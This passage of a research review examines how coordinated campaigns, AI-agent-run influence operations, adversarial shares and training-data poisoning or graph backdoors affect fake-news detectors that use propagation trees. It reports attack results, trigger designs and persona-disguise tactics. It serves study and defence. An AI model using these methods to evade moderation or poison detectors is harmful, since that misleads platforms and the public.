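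Li and Gao argue that this favours misinformation because misinformation attracts relatively more quick reactions. Among 2024 US election posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33 percent of engagement for those linking to low-credibility websites and 46 percent for those linking to high-credibility ones. They then rebuilt the ranking system and simulated how posts would spread under different rules. Changing the weights did little to narrow the gap in exposure and sometimes widened it. Requiring a minimum of predicted replies and quote posts before a post could get its full score narrowed the gap significantly.

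This evidence comes from a simulation that classifies posts by the website they link to, not by whether the claim is true. It also cannot explain the pattern Vosoughi and colleagues found, since their data end in 2017. But it suggests that infectiousness depends on the ranking system as well as the story. A detector trained under one version of the system may learn a difference in infectiousness that changes when the company revises the system. In August 2026, for example, X published new weights that cut the value of a reply from 13.5 to 5.

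### What trained detectors respond to

The evidence so far concerns differences in the data, and a trained detector might not use all of them. Zhu and colleagues provide some evidence on what detectors use by repeating parts of their attack and changing one element at a time. In one test, they varied the content of the added posts. The detectors in this test used the text of posts as node features, including the three versions of UPFD, which normally use the sharers' histories. The table shows the percentage of stories misclassified.

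| Detector and data | Before attack | Empty posts | Random existing text | Selected existing text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-GCN, Politifact | 12 | 14 | 20 | 91 |
| UPFD with GCN, Politifact | 10 | 13 | 19 | 95 |
| UPFD with GraphSAGE, Politifact | 11 | 13 | 14 | 68 |
| UPFD with GAT, Politifact | 11 | 12 | 12 | 48 |
| Bi-GCN, Gossipcop | 4 | 12 | 12 | 71 |
| UPFD with GCN, Gossipcop | 3 | 4 | 17 | 70 |
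| UPFD with GraphSAGE, Gossipcop | 2 | 2 | 20 | 27 |
| UPFD with GAT, Gossipcop | 2 | 2 | 25 | 39 |

Adding empty posts makes a tree larger and changes the degrees of its nodes and often its breadth, yet on Politifact it raised the error rates by only 1 to 3 percentage points. Adding posts with selected text raised them by 37 to 85 points. So the attack changed verdicts mainly through the content of the new posts, and very little through the tree's growth.

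The main exception is Bi-GCN on Gossipcop. Empty posts raised its error rate from 4 to 12 percent, as much as random text did. The shape of the spread may not be the cause, because the researchers represented an empty post as a list of zeros. In a network that averages its nodes, adding many such posts moves the average towards zero, even if the network ignores how the posts connect.

In another test, Zhu and colleagues varied where the added posts attached to the tree, this time with the sharers' histories as node features. The attacker attached every post to the story itself, attached each to a random related post, or used a substitute detector to choose the positions.

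| UPFD version and data | Before attack | Attached to the story | Attached at random | Chosen positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Politifact | 17 | 79 | 37 | 84 |
| GraphSAGE, Politifact | 19 | 81 | 86 | 90 |
| GAT, Politifact | 20 | 48 | 48 | 50 |
| GCN, Gossipcop | 4 | 82 | 39 | 84 |
| GraphSAGE, Gossipcop | 3 | 63 | 61 | 68 |
| GAT, Gossipcop | 4 | 56 | 62 | 70 |

Position made a large difference only for the GCN, whose error rate was more than 40 points lower with random positions than with the other two methods. For GraphSAGE and the GAT, the three methods gave results within 9 points of each other on Politifact and within 14 on Gossipcop. Even badly placed accounts sharply raised the error rates of these two detectors, which therefore seem to respond mainly to which accounts join the tree. The GCN uses the edges, so the third view does not hold equally for every design.

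Neither test shows that the detectors would work as well without any structure. A detector could be unaffected by extra empty posts and still use how the real posts connect. All these detectors had informative node features during training, so they had little need to learn from the shape. The empty posts might have had a much stronger effect on a detector trained on shape alone.

### Detectors without edges, and edges without features

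Dou and colleagues tested this more directly by training the same detector, UPFD, with and without the edges. Without them, its accuracy was only 4 points lower on Politifact, or about nine stories, and 1.6 points lower on Gossipcop. Half the stories in each collection are false, so guessing would be right half the time. The detector without edges kept 89 percent of its advantage over guessing on Politifact and 96 percent on Gossipcop.

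The edges in those trees are estimates, and deleting badly inferred ones might barely affect detection even if the real paths were informative. The edge-free detector also still had data on which accounts had shared each story. Those data also come from the story's spread, though not from the shape of that spread, and they are what a user-post graph records.

By contrast, Cai and Zafarani gave their classifiers the shape of each tree but no text or account information. They used Weibo22, a collection of 2,761 Weibo posts with two possible labels, and 766 trees from Twitter16, which has four. The table gives accuracies in percent. The first row is the accuracy of always choosing the most common label, calculated from the number of posts with each label.

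| Method | Weibo22 | Twitter16 |
|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the most common label | 54.8 | 26.8 |
| Common structural features | 59.7 | 33.0 |
| Features based on eigenvalues | 59.4 | 33.6 |
| GCN with random node features | 48.9 | 27.4 |

The shape therefore improves on the simplest possible guess by about 5 to 7 points. Some of that could come from size, since both sets of features include the number of accounts or bounds related to it. The GCN did no better than guessing, but the test was hard because its node features were random numbers, which it had to learn to ignore from at most a few thousand trees.

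Lyu and colleagues' detector, which used only links, correctly classified about two thirds of new Weibo and Twitter messages. However, its links also connected messages with authors in common, so it could learn from an account's other messages as well as from the shape of a cascade.

### Differences that common features miss

If common structural features carry little signal, the problem could be the choice of features. Cai and Zafarani argue this using the eigenvalues of each tree. One of these, the algebraic connectivity, is low when a tree is easy to split into large pieces. It is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the tree's Laplacian, a matrix with each node's degree on the diagonal and −1 wherever two nodes share an edge. Its value is 1 for a broadcast to four accounts, 0.52 for Ana's tree and 0.38 for a chain of five.

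Cai and Zafarani compared true and false posts on Weibo22 within groups of similarly sized trees, so their results bear directly on the argument from matching. True posts usually had higher algebraic connectivity, a sign of more compact trees, which fits the older finding that false stories spread deeper. Trees of false posts also appeared more fragmented, based on a related eigenvalue.

The largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records which nodes share an edge is higher when a tree has highly connected hubs. It was higher for false posts among small trees but higher for true posts among large ones. An average over all sizes could hide this reversal, so Cai and Zafarani warn against concluding, without taking size into account, that false news spreads more broadly.

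These results weaken the general claim that true and false cascades of the same size have the same shape. But they come from a different dataset, Weibo22, which covers 2019 to 2022. More than half of its events concern COVID-19, so differences in topic or in how the posts were collected could contribute to the results. Cai and Zafarani also report average differences within size groups without saying whether each is statistically significant.

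The eigenvalues can distinguish trees that look identical by the usual measures, such as the two nine-node trees described earlier. But in classification, the 35 eigenvalue features did no better than the common ones on Weibo22 and only half a point better on Twitter16. Either the additional detail has little to do with whether a post is true, or these collections are too small for a classifier to learn how to use it. A platform could test this with far more cascades and its own records of which reshare each user clicked. If a user had seen several reshares, the platform would still have to decide which one was the source.

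## What real coordinated campaigns do to diffusion

In the published attacks, every added share is meant to change a detector's verdict. Real operators mostly want people to see a message, and may never think about a detector. If they share differently as a result, the attacks' success rates in tests are a poor guide to what happens on a live platform.

### Early retweets, close to the source

Cinelli and colleagues looked for coordinated accounts in about 11.3 million tweets from the month before the 2019 UK general election. They described each account by the tweets it had retweeted, giving less weight to popular tweets because thousands of unconnected people may share those. The similarity of accounts *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between their weighted lists:

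$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v)=\frac{x_u\cdot x_v}{\lVert x_u\rVert\,\lVert x_v\rVert}$$

If two accounts have each retweeted four tweets of equal weight, and three of the four are the same, their similarity is 0.75. Cinelli and colleagues kept the 1 percent of pairs with the highest similarity and labelled every account in those pairs as coordinated, which came to 1,192 of 205,277 retweeters. The label can include fake accounts as well as party volunteers who eagerly share the same messages. Nobody checked whether the tweets were true, so the results describe coordinated sharing, not the spread of false news.

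The researchers then reconstructed 49,331 cascades in which at least one coordinated account had retweeted an original post by a non-coordinated author. The study therefore shows how coordinated accounts amplify other people's posts, but leaves out cascades they started themselves. The table gives averages.

| | Coordinated accounts | Other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Steps from the original post | 1.26 | 1.56 |
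| Minutes between the post and the retweet | 259 | 354 |
| Direct retweets received | 0.61 | 0.53 |

Coordinated accounts arrived about an hour and a half earlier and sat closer to the root. The second finding follows partly from the first, because the reconstruction attaches each retweet to the most recent earlier sharer whom the account follows, and an early account has few earlier sharers to attach to. The difference in retweets received is less certain. Cinelli and colleagues call it significant, but across repeated samples of the accounts, the coordinated average had a standard deviation of 0.12, which is larger than the gap of 0.08.

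Some of the speed may also come from heavy use of Twitter rather than coordination. Cinelli and colleagues write that all the accounts they compared were in the top 1 percent by number of retweets. But 205,277 accounts are about 17 percent of the users in the collection, so the comparison group must include many people who used Twitter far less.

To a detector, early retweets close to the root resemble the twenty direct reshares in the earlier broadcast example, which hardly changed depth or structural virality. The average behaviour in the UK data is very different from the chain of twenty. If a platform wants a verdict within hours, early arrival matters more than position, because few ordinary accounts have shared the post by then.

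### Small cascades and the limit near one half

Larger cascades contain a smaller proportion of coordinated accounts. To see whether chance could explain this, Cinelli and colleagues shuffled the labels "coordinated" and "not coordinated" among the accounts while keeping their overall proportions. The real coordinated accounts were more concentrated in small cascades than the shuffled ones. They concluded that coordination helps a cascade get started, while spontaneous sharing drives its later and deeper stages. This fits what Salamanos and colleagues found for Twitter trolls in the 2016 US election.

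The way the researchers chose the cascades could produce some of this contrast. Every cascade had to contain a coordinated retweeter, so coordinated accounts make up at least 20 percent of any five-account cascade. After shuffling, most cascades that small would contain none, unless the procedure preserved that condition, and Cinelli and colleagues don't mention that it did. The comparison also cannot show how coordinated accounts affect a cascade's size or depth. They may have joined posts that were going to stay small anyway, or retweeted posts that would otherwise have had no retweets.

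To estimate how much of each cascade depended on coordinated accounts, Cinelli and colleagues removed those accounts and counted everyone this cut off from the original post. The results varied widely. In one cascade of 911 accounts, 108 were coordinated, and 82 percent of the ordinary retweeters were downstream of them. In another, 16 of 20 accounts were coordinated, and no ordinary account had retweeted from any of them. Overall, the researchers found no sign that coordinated accounts chose their positions effectively.

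They also counted "mixed" links, which join a coordinated account to an ordinary one. If *x* is the proportion of coordinated accounts in a cascade and *y* the proportion of mixed links, the curve that fitted best was

$$y=0.578\left(1-e^{-3.1x}\right)$$

When 10 percent of the accounts in a cascade are coordinated, about 15 percent of the links are mixed. That share rises to 46 percent when half the accounts are coordinated, but only to 52 percent when 75 percent are. Cinelli and colleagues conclude that once coordinated accounts make up half of a cascade, adding more attracts no more ordinary users, so using a small, well-aimed group is more efficient.

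That conclusion goes beyond what the curve measures, because a link counts as mixed in either direction. If ten coordinated accounts retweet an ordinary user's post and nobody else does, every link is mixed, although the ten have recruited no one. This seems to happen often. In a single tree where three quarters of the accounts are coordinated, only about a quarter of the links can lead to an ordinary account. The curve shows 52 percent of links as mixed, so at least half of those would have to be coordinated accounts retweeting ordinary ones.

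Even if coordinated accounts could recruit few other users, that would not limit an attack on a detector. A detector that averages over sharers counts the coordinated accounts themselves, whether or not anyone else shares the story.

### Measuring influence against the best possible placement

Whether coordinated accounts are good at spreading messages depends on what the same number of accounts could have achieved. Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, define influence as the number of ordinary accounts that retweeted directly from a coordinated one. For a cascade *c* with *k* coordinated accounts, they divide the observed influence by the highest value that any placement of *k* accounts in the same tree could give:

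$$\rho_k(c)=\frac{I_{\mathrm{obs}}(c,k)}{I_{\mathrm{opt}}(c,k)}$$

In the water story's tree, Ben, Cara and Dev retweeted Ana, and Eve retweeted Dev. If Dev is the only coordinated account, the observed influence is 1, because only Eve retweeted Dev. The best position for a single account is Ana's, which has an influence of 3, so the ratio is one third.

Trying every placement would take too long in a large tree, so the program starts from the accounts that nobody retweeted and moves towards the root. For each account, and for every number of coordinated accounts up to *k*, it stores the best result for the branch below if the account is coordinated and the best result if it isn't. It then combines the branches. The running time grows in proportion to *nk*², where *n* is the number of accounts in the tree.

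Di Marco and colleagues applied this to the 4,116 UK cascades that had at least 15 accounts, at least one coordinated account, and no connected piece larger than 4,000 accounts. High ratios occurred mainly in small cascades with few coordinated accounts. As cascade size and the number of coordinated accounts grew, the ratio fell quickly and settled around 0.1, so coordinated accounts in larger cascades often had about 10 percent of the influence they could have had.

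This benchmark is harsh on the UK accounts. The best placement can include the root, which is usually the most valuable position, but Cinelli and colleagues selected only posts written by accounts that were not coordinated. If a post has 100 direct retweets, five of them from coordinated accounts that nobody retweeted, those five have an influence of 0. The best placement puts one of them at the root and reaches 96 ordinary accounts, so they score 0 out of a possible 96, even though the selection rule kept them out of the root. A fairer upper bound would keep an ordinary account at the root, and the ratios would then be higher wherever the coordinated accounts had any influence.

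### State-backed campaigns vary widely

Di Marco and colleagues also examined operations that a platform had identified as state-backed, which removes most of the doubt about whether the accounts were coordinated. The data include a control group of users who posted with the same hashtags over the same periods. The researchers had no cascades for these campaigns, so they used retweet networks, 16 of which had at least 500 accounts. The number of accounts belonging to the operation ranged from 7 out of 10,141 in one Russian network to 2,148 out of 5,875 in the network linked to the United Arab Emirates.

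To estimate influence, they simulated a message that starts from all of an operation's accounts at once. Each account that receives the message has one chance to pass it to each neighbour, with a probability of 0.3, and the simulation ends when no new accounts receive it. They compared the number of accounts reached with the number reached from two other starting groups of the same size, one taken from the most tightly linked core of the network, a common way to find influential users, and the other chosen at random.

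The operations often matched the accounts in the core. They tended to do better in most of the Iranian networks and in those of Ecuador and Cuba, while those linked to Russia, China and Thailand generally did worse. The number of accounts in an operation didn't explain the difference (the correlation was 0.14, with a *p*-value of 0.61), so Di Marco and colleagues attribute it to where the accounts sat in the network.

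Outperforming the core is easier than coming close to the best possible placement, because accounts in a tightly linked core tend to have overlapping audiences and a more scattered group can reach more people. The count also includes the starting accounts, which pulls the ratio towards 1 where an operation makes up a large part of the network. Most importantly, the simulation measures how far a message could have travelled if everyone passed messages on with the same probability, and it includes no data on how far any message actually travelled.

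The result may be weak in the UK and strong elsewhere only because the two were measured with different methods. To test this, Di Marco and colleagues extracted one tree from each network, starting from the account with the largest reach, and applied the original ratio. Apart from very small trees, most scored high, including those for Cuba, Ecuador and the Emirates. The researchers conclude that the difference is real and suggest that the UK activity was ineffective or that the method for finding coordinated accounts had picked the wrong ones. Another possible reason is that the UK data was selected for ordinary authors, while the extracted trees could start from an operation's own account. The extracted trees also combine retweets of different posts, so none of them matches the single-story record that a detector would receive.

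### Amplifying a story and disguising its spread

An operator who wants an audience has good reason to have many accounts retweet the same posts soon after they appear, as the UK accounts did. But misleading a detector requires making the record of sharing resemble that of a true story, and this behavior can make that harder. Cinelli and colleagues found their accounts by looking for accounts that repeatedly shared the same posts. Amplifying a hoax could also make it look more suspicious to a detector that has learned to associate large cascades with false stories.

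Disguise also takes effort that an account could spend on promotion. The added shares in Wang and colleagues' indirect attacks do not promote the target and may promote a rival message. An account with a convincing record, which is hard to build, can combine disguise and promotion by sharing the target directly, because the share extends the target's reach and gives the detector favourable evidence.

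The simulated attacks are not unreasonably large compared with the UK data. Wang and colleagues' additions were about 0.3 percent of an average Politifact story's shares, whereas 12 percent of the accounts in the 911-account UK cascade were coordinated. Zhu and colleagues' attacker needed about 130 accounts to double the audience of an average Politifact story. No UK cascade had more than 236 coordinated accounts, and the average cascade had only 16 retweeters, so doubling the audience seems plausible for a small cascade but exceptional for a large one. The simulations differ more from the UK data in timing, because the UK accounts joined early and the simulated attackers join last.

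Operators do disguise their accounts. Candid.Technology, a news site, described an operation that used the AI model Claude to track each fake persona's attributes and past engagement. The operators had instructed the accounts to answer accusations of being bots with humour or sarcasm. That protects an account from suspicious readers, and perhaps from a moderator, but it does not make the pattern of shares look ordinary. Neither the UK data nor the cases made public in 2026 and described below contain evidence of an operator trying to disguise that pattern. Such attempts could easily be missing from these sources, because platforms and AI companies publish descriptions of accounts and messages but seldom release the record of who reshared from whom.

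### Networks of AI-run accounts in 2026

In late August 2026, X announced that it had found a Chinese bot farm of roughly 200,000 accounts, 200 of which had posted about American AI data centres. The headline of TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* mentions "thousands of followers". Darren Linvill, a disinformation researcher at Clemson University, then searched an archive of suspended accounts for a hashtag visible in X's screenshots. Stan (2026) reports in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* that Linvill found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts whose posts had drawn no engagement. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it. Linvill's search covered only some of the 200 accounts, so some of the others may have had an audience.

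A post without retweets has no cascade to measure. But most of these posts were links, several to local news coverage of an electricity auction. In a user-post graph, each link to an article adds an edge whether or not anybody sees the post. A campaign that gets no response from the public could therefore still change the evidence a detector uses to judge a genuine article, unless the platform deletes the edges when it suspends the accounts.

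A second case was more automated. In the New York Times article *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had used AI agents, programs that can operate software and complete tasks on their own. The agents ran on Chinese models that anyone can download and modify. US officials and security researchers called the campaigns crude, but said that hundreds of agents had opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, written the posts and coordinated the messages.

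*Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a longer reprint of the article, reports that the Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans, tagged journalists and politicians in comments, and had nearly 80,000 followers. An Israeli company's agents created thousands of accounts that replied to posts about the country's coming election, some supporting Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and some opposing him. They may have taken both sides as camouflage or to inflame the argument, but the article doesn't give a reason.

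The Iranian campaign is probably the one described in Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026), since the targets, personas and anti-Republican memes match. Meta removed 4 Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts. If these were the whole operation, they averaged more than 2,000 followers each, but neither article reports how many people reshared the posts.

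AI companies can see what the operators of such campaigns ask their models to write, but they usually have no record of how the posts later spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to the radio station WDBO, it includes nine influence operations, some of them by groups that created hundreds of ordinary-looking accounts and used them to promote one political view over a week. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably Chinese, that the company banned.

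### How autonomous these campaigns are

A month after the New York Times article, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* that there was "no clear evidence" of fully autonomous AI swarms conducting influence operations at scale. They define a swarm strictly, as many agents with persistent identities or roles that coordinate, divide the work among themselves and adapt to what happens. They distinguish this from people using AI to write posts and from centrally managed networks of fake personas.

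The two descriptions can both be right. Agents that open accounts and publish coordinated messages have automated the work of a troll farm, but they may not have learned from the public's reaction or changed their plan. The word "crude" suggests that they did little of either. The New York Times article also relies largely on unnamed officials, and nobody has published data that would let others judge how much the agents decided for themselves. Schroeder and colleagues expect people and AI to run campaigns together before fully autonomous swarms appear. People would supply strategy, local knowledge and credibility, while AI would supply volume, translation and consistent personas.

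How accounts share affects a propagation-based detector more than how autonomous they are. A thousand accounts that retweet one post within a minute leave the same record whether one person, a simple script or a thousand agents direct them. Agents would change what the detector sees if they could easily vary their timing and targets, or keep many accounts active long enough to build convincing histories.

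### Realistic text and realistic diffusion

Campaigns can now largely rely on language models to write like ordinary users. Schroeder and colleagues cite research on a state-backed campaign that published more articles after it adopted AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. Realistic diffusion is harder to produce. An operator can have agents reshare one another's posts, but a realistic cascade also needs reactions from ordinary people. DiResta (2026) likewise notes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI-assisted campaigns are growing in quantity and quality, but that whether they influence public opinion is still an open question.

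Di Marco and colleagues cite evidence that autonomous agents based on language models can reproduce coordination patterns similar to those of real campaigns without direct human control. *IO Factory* (2026) describes a simulator that follows an AI-run campaign from beginning to end, so that researchers can trace each step and compare different versions. Because the audience is also simulated, results such as greater trust in a source cannot show whether real people would share the posts.

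Huang (2026), in *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents*, compared simulated cascades with four real ones from the social network Bluesky, three of hateful posts and one of entertainment commentary, each with more than 2,000 accounts. For each account, an agent estimated the probability that the user would reshare the post, given the post, a profile inferred from the user's posts, and information about the account's neighbours. The program then decided each reshare at random with that probability. The agents represent ordinary users, not an operator's accounts, so the experiment tests the part of a cascade that an operator cannot control.

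The agents reproduced who reshared a post much better than how it spread. Between 97 and 100 percent of the people who reshared the real hateful posts were hostile to the targeted group, compared with 98 to 100 percent in the simulation. The average error in structural virality was 0.73, where the real values were between 2.2 and 2.5. Simple rules that ignored the post's content did worse, with errors of about 1.06. The smallest error, 0.57, came from a version in which all accounts shared one agent with no individual profiles, so more realistic personas alone did not produce the most realistic shape.

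A more basic problem was size, because the simulated posts could travel only along links between followers. Even when every account passed the post on, the simulated posts reached only 8 to 24 percent of the accounts in the real hateful cascades, compared with 87 percent for the entertainment post. Huang suggests that most people found the hateful posts through Bluesky's feeds. Better agents could not remove this limit, because the simulation would still lack the other routes by which posts spread. An operator planning a realistic cascade would face a similar difficulty, because outsiders do not know which users a platform's ranking system will show a post to.

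That operator would also find no single pattern to copy in the real cascades. The first three hateful cascades were broad and shallow, with depths of 4 to 6, while the entertainment post had a depth of 40. But the three hateful cascades Huang added later had depths of 24 to 38. The reconstruction may exaggerate these differences. It attached any sharer who followed no earlier sharer directly to the original post, so a cascade looks shallow when few of its sharers follow one another.

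Realistic text can still help mislead a detector even if the cascade is unrealistic, because detectors such as UPFD also use the sharers' past posts. An agent can write hundreds of plausible posts for very little money, so convincing histories would be less scarce than the simulated budgets assume. But the account also has to survive long enough to publish them. The data-centre accounts that Linvill found published only two or three posts each, whereas the Iranian ones were active during the first half of the year.

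## Manipulated cascades in the training data

A campaign's shares can remain in the record for years after it ends, and someone may later train a detector on them. The evasion tests by Wang and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues don't cover this case because they start with a detector trained on clean data. In poisoning, the manipulated shares are already in the data when the detector is trained, so they can change its verdicts on stories that the attacker's accounts never interacted with.

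### What an outsider can corrupt

A training example consists of a story's record of shares and a label. Anyone with an account can add to the record, but the label usually comes from a fact-checker such as PolitiFact, which will not rate a hoax true just because 500 accounts shared it. *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Ma and Dai, 2026) makes the same distinction for fake-account detection. Attackers can easily register new accounts and connect them to others, but they can hardly reach the protected internal system where Twitter keeps its labels for fake accounts.

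However, an operator can often predict the label, because someone who invents a story knows that it is false. The operator cannot control whether anyone will check the story or whether it will end up in a training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes a similar attacker of language models, who can only publish on the open web and whose influence is therefore "indirect and probabilistic".

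The attacker may want to make the detector worse overall or to cause particular mistakes. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) gives the example of a business or political group that adds fake likes, shares and comments to the data behind a recommendation system, so that certain users see more of its content. The system's overall performance barely changes, which makes the attack hard to notice. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern, called a trigger, in training examples that carry one label, and later adds the trigger to anything they want the detector to give that label.

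### Learning that bots mean falsehood

A detector can learn a harmful rule from manipulated cascades even if nobody meant to poison its training data. Suppose a platform trains a detector on 100 false and 100 true stories, and bot operators have mostly promoted the false ones.

| | False stories | True stories |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by bots | 80 | 10 |
| Not shared by bots | 20 | 90 |

Calling a story false whenever bots have shared it, and true otherwise, gives the right answer for 170 of the 200 stories, or 85 percent. A detector that also uses other evidence would learn how much weight to give to bot sharing. False stories are eight times as likely as true ones to have been shared by bots, so the presence of bots multiplies the odds that a story is false by 8. Their absence divides those odds by 4.5, because 90 percent of true stories have no bots, compared with 20 percent of false ones.

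Now a hoax spreads entirely through real people. Its wording suggests odds of 3 to 1 that it is false, but the absence of bots lowers them to 0.67 to 1, and the detector calls it true. Meanwhile, bots boost an accurate report whose wording suggests odds of 4 to 1 that it is true. The odds that it is false rise from 1 in 4 to 2 to 1, and the detector calls it false. The weights were correct for the training stories, but they fail when operators change which stories they promote. (The calculation treats wording and bots as independent evidence.)

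The same table shows how attackers can poison training data without changing any labels. If bots had shared another 70 of the true stories, they would have been equally common among true and false stories, and their presence would not have helped the detector tell the two apart.

### Bots in the benchmark data

A detector is more likely to learn this shortcut when bots are spread more unevenly between true and false stories. Shu, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of User Profiles for Fake News Detection*, measured this imbalance in FakeNewsNet with Botometer, a program that scores how likely an account is to be a bot. They counted the accounts that scored above 0.5.

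| Collection | Bots among sharers of fake stories | Bots among sharers of real stories |
|---|---|---|
| Politifact | 9,231 of 64,901 (14%) | 11,257 of 82,163 (14%) |
| Gossipcop | 26,879 of 127,446 (21%) | 11,854 of 62,516 (19%) |

The data that attack studies treat as clean contain many probable bots, but they make up nearly equal shares of the accounts spreading false and true stories. At the Politifact rates, a story with 130 sharers would have about 18.5 bots if it were false and 17.8 if it were true, and either number would typically vary by about four by chance. The number of bots would therefore be almost useless for telling whether a story is false, unless bots were concentrated on particular stories.

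Raw counts can give a different impression. *Credulous Users and Fake News* (2020) reports that 25,818 bots tweeted at least one fake story and 14,620 tweeted at least one real one. But on Gossipcop, more than twice as many bots shared fake stories as real ones mainly because twice as many accounts overall did.

The survey *Combating Fake News* (2019) reports another measurement, from a sample of 10,000 Twitter users. Almost 22 percent of those who had posted fake news were bots, compared with about 9 percent of those who had posted real news. At those rates, a story with 130 sharers would have about 29 bots if false and 12 if true, a difference that a detector could easily exploit. Whether the shortcut exists thus seems to depend heavily on how researchers choose the accounts.

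In *Social Bot-Aware Graph Neural Network for Early Rumor Detection*, Huang, Lv and colleagues (2022) trained a bot scorer on account profiles and applied it to Twitter15, Twitter16 and a Weibo collection. It flagged more bot-like accounts around false and unverified rumours than around true rumours and ordinary posts, especially in the first five minutes. It also classified most of the accounts that started rumours as bots, which is hard to take literally. The scorer may have partly learned to tell prominent accounts from obscure ones, because about 7,900 of the 47,530 human accounts in its training data came from collections of celebrities and verified users.

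### Testing detectors without the bots

Shu, Zhou and colleagues removed the accounts that Botometer flagged, averaged the profile features of each story's remaining sharers, and trained a classifier on those averages. It was 91 percent accurate on Politifact and 97 percent on Gossipcop, so a detector can do well without those bots. They did not run the same test with the bots left in, and their filter would miss paid humans and well-disguised accounts.

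Account age was by far the most useful feature. Shu, Zhou and colleagues suggest that people create new accounts to spread fake news, but they also report that typical sharers of fake stories had registered earlier than typical sharers of real ones, by about 132 days on Politifact and 49 on Gossipcop. The classifier may have learned something about these particular audiences that has little to do with fake accounts.

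Huang, Lv and colleagues built their bot scores into a rumour detector, then replaced the scores with random numbers. Accuracy fell from 93.8 to 93.1 percent on Twitter15, from 94.6 to 92.7 on Twitter16 and from 95.7 to 94.8 on Weibo. The scores therefore added little to the detector's accuracy, although it could still have learned about bots from the accounts' connections.

Neither experiment tests the failure in the example above. Testing it would require training a detector with the bots present, then removing them from false test stories and adding them to true ones.

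Detectors do learn other accidental cues from these benchmarks. *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks* (2022) traces some of them to the way researchers gathered the posts. The paper shows the problem with a simple classifier given only the number of interactions each post received and the period they covered. Such cues had no effect on Pheme, whose posts all came from a single source. Coordinated accounts can change both numbers, so a detector that relied on them would be easy to mislead.

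### Backdoors in other kinds of graph

Experiments that poison a rumour detector are rare, and the best-documented results come from other graphs.

In *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2020), the task closest to rumour detection was recognising fake Twitter accounts. Each of the 1,481 graphs showed one account, the accounts it followed or was followed by, and the links among them. The only node feature was degree, so the classifier could learn only from the graph's structure. The researchers altered 5 percent of the training graphs. In each, they picked 13 nodes, replaced the links among them with a dense random pattern, and changed the graph's label to "genuine". They then added the pattern to the graphs of fake accounts in the test data.

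| Where the pattern appeared | Fake accounts classified as genuine |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 19% |
| Training graphs only | 28% |
| Test graphs only | 24% |
| Both | 82% |

Accuracy on unaltered graphs fell only from 71 to 69 percent, so an ordinary accuracy check would probably have missed the backdoor.

Much of this does not carry over to news. An outsider cannot change a fact-checker's label or delete links between other people's accounts. The pattern also could not exist in a propagation tree, because it linked about 80 percent of the possible pairs among its 13 nodes, and 13 nodes in a tree can have at most 12 links, or 15 percent of the pairs. A user-post graph has no links between accounts. A retweet network could contain such a pattern, but it would be easy to notice.

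Sun and Dai (2025), in *A Semantic and Clean-label Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks*, changed no labels. They took training graphs that already had the desired label and replaced a few nodes with a type of node that was unimportant in the other class. With 3 percent of the training graphs poisoned and three nodes replaced in each, the attack succeeded more than 99 percent of the time on all five datasets. In the same comparison, the trigger from Xu and Picek's *Poster: Clean-label Backdoor Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2022), which is made only of links, succeeded 20 to 58 percent of the time, though Xu and Picek had reported up to 98 percent. Sun and Dai attribute the difference to GCNs learning largely from node features, which a links-only trigger lacks. This agrees with Zhu and colleagues' finding that the content of added posts mattered far more than the growth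 of the tree.

However, four of the five datasets describe molecules. The fifth represents tweets as networks of words that average four nodes each, so replacing three nodes replaces most of an average network. A news cascade can be far larger, and an outsider can add accounts to it but cannot replace those already there.

The 3 percent figure amounts to two stories in UPFD's small Politifact training set, but would be 3,000 for a platform with 100,000 labelled stories.

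Zhang, Ma and Dai studied the classification of single nodes, which is closer to judging a story in a user-post graph. They tested four existing backdoor methods on Pubmed, a citation network, without changing any labels. With 100 poisoned nodes, the methods succeeded 22 to 71 percent of the time, and tripling the number of poisoned nodes improved no method by more than a percentage point. Because the training nodes were correctly labelled, the network could learn the right answer from their ordinary neighbours and largely ignore the trigger. Zhang, Ma and Dai designed triggers that the network is more likely to treat as important, and report that these work better.

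They also proved a limit on the older methods. With the terms that describe the network and the data collected into one constant *c*, it is

$$P(\text{target label})\le e^{-c\,k\left(\frac12-\gamma\right)^2}$$

Here *k* is the number of neighbours that matter most to the verdict, and γ is the fraction of them that belong to the trigger, which must be below one half. If *c* is 1 and γ is 0.1, the limit is 20 percent for 10 neighbours and about one in nine million for 100. For news, this suggests that a large and influential audience protects a story against backdoors, much as it does against evasion. But the proof assumes that neighbours' features are independent, and people who share the same story often resemble each other.

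### What retraining changes

A detector that never retrains cannot learn from new poisoned data, but it also keeps applying outdated rules. *VertexSerum* (2023), a paper on privacy attacks in social networks, points out that GNNs on such networks need frequent retraining, and that each round gives fake accounts another chance to influence the model.

Retraining can also work against an operator. If accounts with good records help a hoax get past the detector and a fact-checker later rates the hoax false, those accounts' shares become training examples of how false stories spread. The next version of the detector may then treat shares from those accounts as a sign that a story is false. The platform can't make this correction until the fact-check is done.

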